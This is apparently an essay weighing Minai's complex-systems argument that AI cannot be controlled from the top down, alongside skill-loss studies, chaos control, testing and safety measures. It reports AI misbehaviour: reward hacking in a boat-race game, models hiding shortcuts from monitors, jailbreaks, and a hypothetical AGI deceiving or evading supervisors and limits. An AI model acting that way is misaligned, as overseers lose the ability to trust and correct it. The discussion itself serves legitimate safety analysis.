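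| Experiment | Participants analyzed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could have the assistant solve those problems for them. The researchers dropped 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. When they screened people with an unaided pretest instead, the gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

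It is also unclear whether anyone lost an ability. The control group had just practiced without AI, so some of the gap may come from practice that the AI group missed. In the improved fractions experiment, 61% of AI users said they mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for answers may differ in other ways.

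A later experiment found no clear loss from access alone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) also used fractions, with 704 participants, but its assistant gave complete answers only when explicitly asked. People who had practiced with the assistant got 62% of the test problems right, against 65% for those who had practiced alone. That difference could easily be chance, although the study was too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. Some participants saw messages during practice about how much work they were handing over and what this meant for their learning. They asked for fewer complete answers and did better on the test, though the evidence for the improvement was fairly weak.

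Other trials have had mixed results. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of this research, Fan (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that no existing study justifies a claim about whole populations in either direction.

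Most of these people were still learning the skill in question. There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. The best-known case is an observational study of experienced endoscopists in Poland, cited by Maier and colleagues. After months of working with AI, the endoscopists found precancerous growths in about 22% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from about 28% before they started using AI. Other things may have changed in those months, but this study is closer to Minai's claim than the evidence about learners is.

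There is even less evidence that weaker ability in turn leads people to use AI more. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, making unaided work feel harder and the next request more tempting. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which cheaper AI help led people to use more of it, and those who requested help did worse after it was removed. This is consistent with a feedback loop between AI use and weaker ability, but covers only part of it.

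Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, wrote equations for the whole cycle. In one version, reasoning gradually contributes less to building knowledge, until the stable level of human ability disappears. A society in that position might see a mild decline for years and then a steep one. The researchers call irreversible decline a modeling hypothesis because no long-term study has yet observed it.

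Theoretical computer science offers an example of the last step, in which new situations come to require the machine. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, it therefore requires authors to explain each paper in a 20-to-30-minute video. An author must appear in the video and give the talk, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The committee also limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human.

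The video resembles the unaided test in the experiments, except that it tests understanding rather than the ability to find a proof. A researcher who could never have proved a theorem may study an AI's proof and explain it very well. This may be the kind of dependence Minai is prepared to accept.

STOC lets both authors and reviewers use language models. One reason it makes papers public is that reviewers can then give them to a model without breaching confidentiality. Reviewers may need that help because submissions have increased. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC lists 1,665. If AI produced much of that increase and reviewers now use AI to cope with it, the conference has gone through the loop Minai describes within a year.

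That reading is plausible, but the committee did not estimate how many of the extra papers exist because of AI, or how many authors don't understand their own work. It calls the new rules experiments, and it will not tell authors its decisions until February 1, 2027.

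## What the argument implies for predicting and controlling AI

Minai concludes that nobody can control AI from the top down. His inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Analyzing the parts of a complex system does not allow anyone to predict its large-scale behavior.
2. A complex adaptive system keeps changing, so any fixed model of it goes out of date.
3. Therefore top-down control, by commands or by a design imposed from outside, is impossible.

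He adds that tests cannot cover situations nobody foresaw, and that nobody can give a credible probability to an event without precedent.

The conclusion follows only with the further premise that control requires the kind of prediction the first two premises rule out. That premise is false for some systems, and it is unclear whether it is true for AI.

### Prediction without analyzing the parts

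Analyzing a system's parts is only one way to predict it. Krakauer and colleagues require a simpler description for emergence, and finding that description makes a system easier to predict. Nobody could have predicted which of Sugiyama's drivers would stop first, but the density of cars is a fair guide to whether a jam will form. In the one-lane traffic model, flow peaks at 60 cars per kilometer. Traffic lights on the entry ramps can hold cars back as density approaches 60, without a model of any individual driver.

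Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, cites a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that as language models grow, their preferences converge on coherent value systems, some of which rank AIs above people. Minai rightly treats this as a warning. But coherence may also make the models easier to predict. If a model with coherent preferences prefers A to B and B to C, an observer can expect it to choose A over C. Minai replies, fairly, that researchers who probe a model's values will miss any that they failed to imagine.

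### Control without a forecast

A standard example from chaos theory, which Minai doesn't use, shows that control can work where forecasting fails. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1 and keep replacing it with *r*·*x*(1 − *x*), where *r* is 3.9. The values jump about without settling down. An error of one part in a billion in the starting value usually ruins a forecast within about 40 steps. One value, 0.7436, would repeat forever, but it is unstable, and a small deviation from it nearly doubles at each step.

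In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method for holding such a system near an unstable point. The controller waits until the path happens to come close to that point and then adjusts *r* slightly. Suppose *x* is 0.7486, which is 0.0050 too high.

| Value of *r* for one step | Next value of *x* | Distance from 0.7436 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.90 (no correction) | 0.7340 | 0.0096 |
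| 3.95 (right correction) | 0.7434 | 0.0002 |
| 3.85 (correction in the wrong direction) | 0.7246 | 0.0190 |

After the right correction, the next one needs to be only about 0.002, and the controller can keep going this way indefinitely. Nobody has to know where the uncontrolled path would have gone. Later that year, William Ditto and colleagues used the method on a metal ribbon that swayed chaotically in a magnetic field.

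So a system can be unpredictable and still controllable. This doesn't show that AI can be controlled, because the method needs a measurable state and a good local model of what a correction will do. A controller with the wrong model makes things worse, as the last row shows. The map has one variable and a known formula, but nobody yet knows which few quantities to measure in a language model, or exactly how a change in training will shift them. On the other hand, the target is larger for AI, because acceptable behavior covers a wide range rather than a single point.

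### Adaptation and testing

The premise about adaptation applies only partly to present systems. A deployed language model's weights usually stay fixed, so its developer can test the same network that users will get and restore an earlier version if a new one causes problems. Nobody can do that with a city or an employee. The model's behavior can still change, because users discover new tricks and some AI agents carry notes from one task to the next.

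Minai is mainly concerned with future agents that have artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines general intelligence as an agent's ability to exploit its environment for its own ends in almost every situation it meets there. He thinks such an agent must keep learning throughout its life, or it would lose this ability as the environment changed. It could therefore pass every test before release and behave differently a year later. This is a good reason to distrust tests of machines that learn continually, but it gives less reason to distrust tests of models that don't.

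Minai's complaint about unforeseen situations applies to fixed models too. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about three times in 10,000. A model that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this estimate holds only for situations like those in the tests.

A deliberate search for failures can find problems that a sample of normal use would miss, though it cannot prove that none remain. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. The attack exposed a flaw that let amateurs beat the program consistently, which its strength in ordinary games had not revealed.

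### Takeover and events without precedent

In "Fearing Artificial Intelligence" (2015), Minai regarded a takeover by truly intelligent machines as a distant threat, though perhaps less distant than people might like. In his 2023 essay on operational risks, he promised a second part on the essential risks. That part seems not to have appeared, but the 2025 paper covers much of that subject.

Minai calls it "likely, if not certain" that agents with significant general intelligence will become feasible in the near future. He writes that if they become much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. The agents may or may not turn out to be benevolent, and he doesn't expect a kill switch to help.

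Minai gives no numerical probability for a takeover, which is consistent with his view of unprecedented events. But "likely, if not certain" is a rough probability for something that has never happened, so he can't hold the strictest form of that view.

Engineers sometimes estimate the chance of an unprecedented event by combining the failure rates of parts. In 1975 a US government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that a nuclear reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With around 60 reactors running in the country, that implied a roughly 1% chance of a meltdown in one of them over the next three and a half years. In March 1979 a core at Three Mile Island partly melted. The details of the accident support Minai's suspicion of such numbers, although one accident doesn't refute a 1% estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a maintenance tag covered the lights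 showing the position of certain valves, so the operators did not notice that a critical one was closed. An analyst who lists the failure rates of valves and lights can easily miss the possibility that a tag will hide a working light.

For AI, people don't even agree on a list of parts whose failure rates could be combined to calculate the chance of a takeover. Estimates of that chance are therefore judgments, and people should treat them as such, but this doesn't justify acting as if the chance were zero.

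### Bounded alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act consistently with human norms and preferences. In 2025, Minai rejects complete alignment and near-total control. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that top-down control is impossible, and it is easier to defend.

Minai gives the example of a robot attendant in a nursing home. Nobody could specify in advance everything it should do, so it would have to set its own sub-goals, imagine what might happen, and change its plans when things went wrong. A robot that kept asking for instructions would be worse than useless. But the same abilities would allow it to deceive, disobey and harm people. Minai concludes that an agent cannot be both fully useful and fully safe.

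The argument moves rather quickly from what an agent could do to what it will do. Nurses know how to poison a patient, but almost none ever would. Greater ability makes good behavior harder to guarantee, but it doesn't by itself make the behavior worse.

Minai instead proposes bounded alignment, in which an agent's behavior is almost always acceptable to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He takes the idea from bounded rationality, the theory that people look for good enough choices because they can't find the best ones. Under this proposal, AGI should only have to meet the standard people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

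That may be too low a standard for software. If people give copies of one model a billion tasks a day, and the model behaves unacceptably in one of every million, it will do so 1,000 times a day. Copies also share the same faults, whereas one nurse's bad judgment isn't shared by every other nurse. A system could also meet the "almost all humans" standard while always failing the speakers of one small language.

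### Minai's remedies and his premise

In his 2023 essay, Minai includes regulation among the remedies for operational risks. Although a regulator imposes rules from above, this fits his argument about control if he means only that nobody can dictate the behavior of the whole system. A law that makes companies pay for the damage their systems do changes the conditions under which each company acts, much as an engineer writes the local rules for a swarm of robots. The 2006 book he co-edited also favors this reading, because it treated the control of complex systems as a job for engineers.

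For AGI, Minai recommends three principles:

- Agents and people should be able to understand each other's minds well enough to communicate and cooperate. One way to achieve this is to make the agents more like animals in their drives and mental organization.
- Agents should have innate features that make them easier to align. Some of these could be permanent, and could limit or expose bad behavior before it becomes dangerous.
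- Ethical training should start at the beginning and grow more complex with the agent's abilities, as it does for children.

Minai wants the trained values to go so deep that violating them becomes "mentally intolerable for the agent", but he warns that a learning agent could lose any "factory settings" for good behavior, by dilution or by its own choice. Permanent features and deep early values are factory settings too, so his remedies will fail if the agent can lose them. If they can last, a designer has more control than Minai's premise allows. He concedes that even deep alignment may break down under stress, so his position seems to be that some settings last longer than others, though only experiments can show how much longer.

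### How well training steers a model

Minai thinks present methods produce only "a thin veneer of civility". Developers train a model on huge amounts of data and correct its behavior afterward, which he compares to civilizing an adult who was raised by wolves.

Minai points to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. He also points to the troubling values that Mazeika and colleagues found in models aligned by current methods. He objects that a written constitution, which Anthropic uses in training, can cover only what its writers imagined.

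Trained restraint that fails under a jailbreak isn't necessarily superficial. People of good character can also be tricked or pressured into acting badly, and Minai doesn't hold AGI to a higher standard than them.

Training can change a model's behavior a great deal, though not always in the intended direction. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how OpenAI researchers who were training an AI to write helpful, uplifting responses mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward while tidying the code. Overnight, the AI began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. This resembles the last row of the table for the chaotic map, in which a correction of the right size goes in the wrong direction.

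Controlling the chaotic map requires measuring *x*, but developers often have only a stand-in for what they want. In another OpenAI experiment that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, an AI learned to play a boat-racing game that also gave points for hitting targets. It never finished the race, but it scored more by hitting the same three targets over and over than it could have by following the course. A stand-in can also hide a failure. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, mentions may fall because the model takes fewer shortcuts or because it stops mentioning them, and the developer can't tell which from the count alone.

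In both OpenAI cases, people could inspect the results and retrain the system. Minai worries most about agents that keep learning for years without supervision, and nobody could count on doing the same with them.

### Cloud and Zootopia

Minai describes two possible futures for AI that differ in how easily it could be regulated. In "Cloud", AI is centralized, which makes it fragile but easier to regulate. In "Zootopia", AI is dispersed among many agents and is harder to regulate. Minai now thinks a dispersed future is more likely, with millions or billions of small, autonomous agents operating in the physical world and cyberspace. These agents might use large models in data centers much as people use the internet.

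Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some evidence for dispersal. Rules for companies with closed models do not cover the people who run open ones, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Closed models could disperse too. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a leak or a hack could spread copies beyond the developer's control, and they want developers to avoid open release of the most powerful systems.

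This is still some way from Zootopia. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through data centers that a government could regulate. The models people run are also copies of a few originals, whereas Minai expects extremely diverse agents. He asks whether developers could limit that diversity to a small number of well-understood types, like species of animals. Open weights make such a limit harder to enforce, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

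### Safety measures for systems that will fail

Hendrycks and colleagues also start from complex systems, but they draw more practical conclusions. They rely on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that accidents are inevitable in such systems because nobody can foresee all the interactions among the parts. They conclude that developers should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes, as well as on preventing accidents in the first place. Some organizations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, already run dangerous and complex systems with few disasters.

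Their proposals include:

- Red teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Staged release, in which a developer gives more people access gradually and fixes problems along the way.
- Loose coupling, so that a fault in one part is less likely to bring down the others, as happened in the 2003 blackout.
- Fail-safe design, so that a system fails in the least harmful way.
- Defense in depth, which means several different safeguards in layers.

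None of these measures requires anyone to predict the particular failure. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of failures, one failure in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of failures get past all three for a shared reason, about 20 in 1,000 get through, even though each safeguard still stops 90%. A developer who uses copies of one model to check each other's work may have this problem.

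Minai doubts that monitoring and control will be enough for AGI, because people would have to anticipate how it will fail and because it may out-think its supervisors. The objection is stronger against a monitor that looks for known kinds of misconduct than against a limit on what an agent can reach. A robot with no access to the medicine cabinet can't give the wrong drug, whatever it is thinking. But such limits make an agent less useful, and a clever enough agent might get around them.

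Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim these practices solve the whole problem. They treat the loss of control over systems more intelligent than people as a separate danger, and they expect competition to favor AIs that gain influence at people's expense. They also want companies to make a positive case for safety before they train a new system, including well-founded predictions of its likely abilities. If Minai is right about how little anyone can predict, no company could make that case for AGI, so the requirement would amount to a ban on training it.
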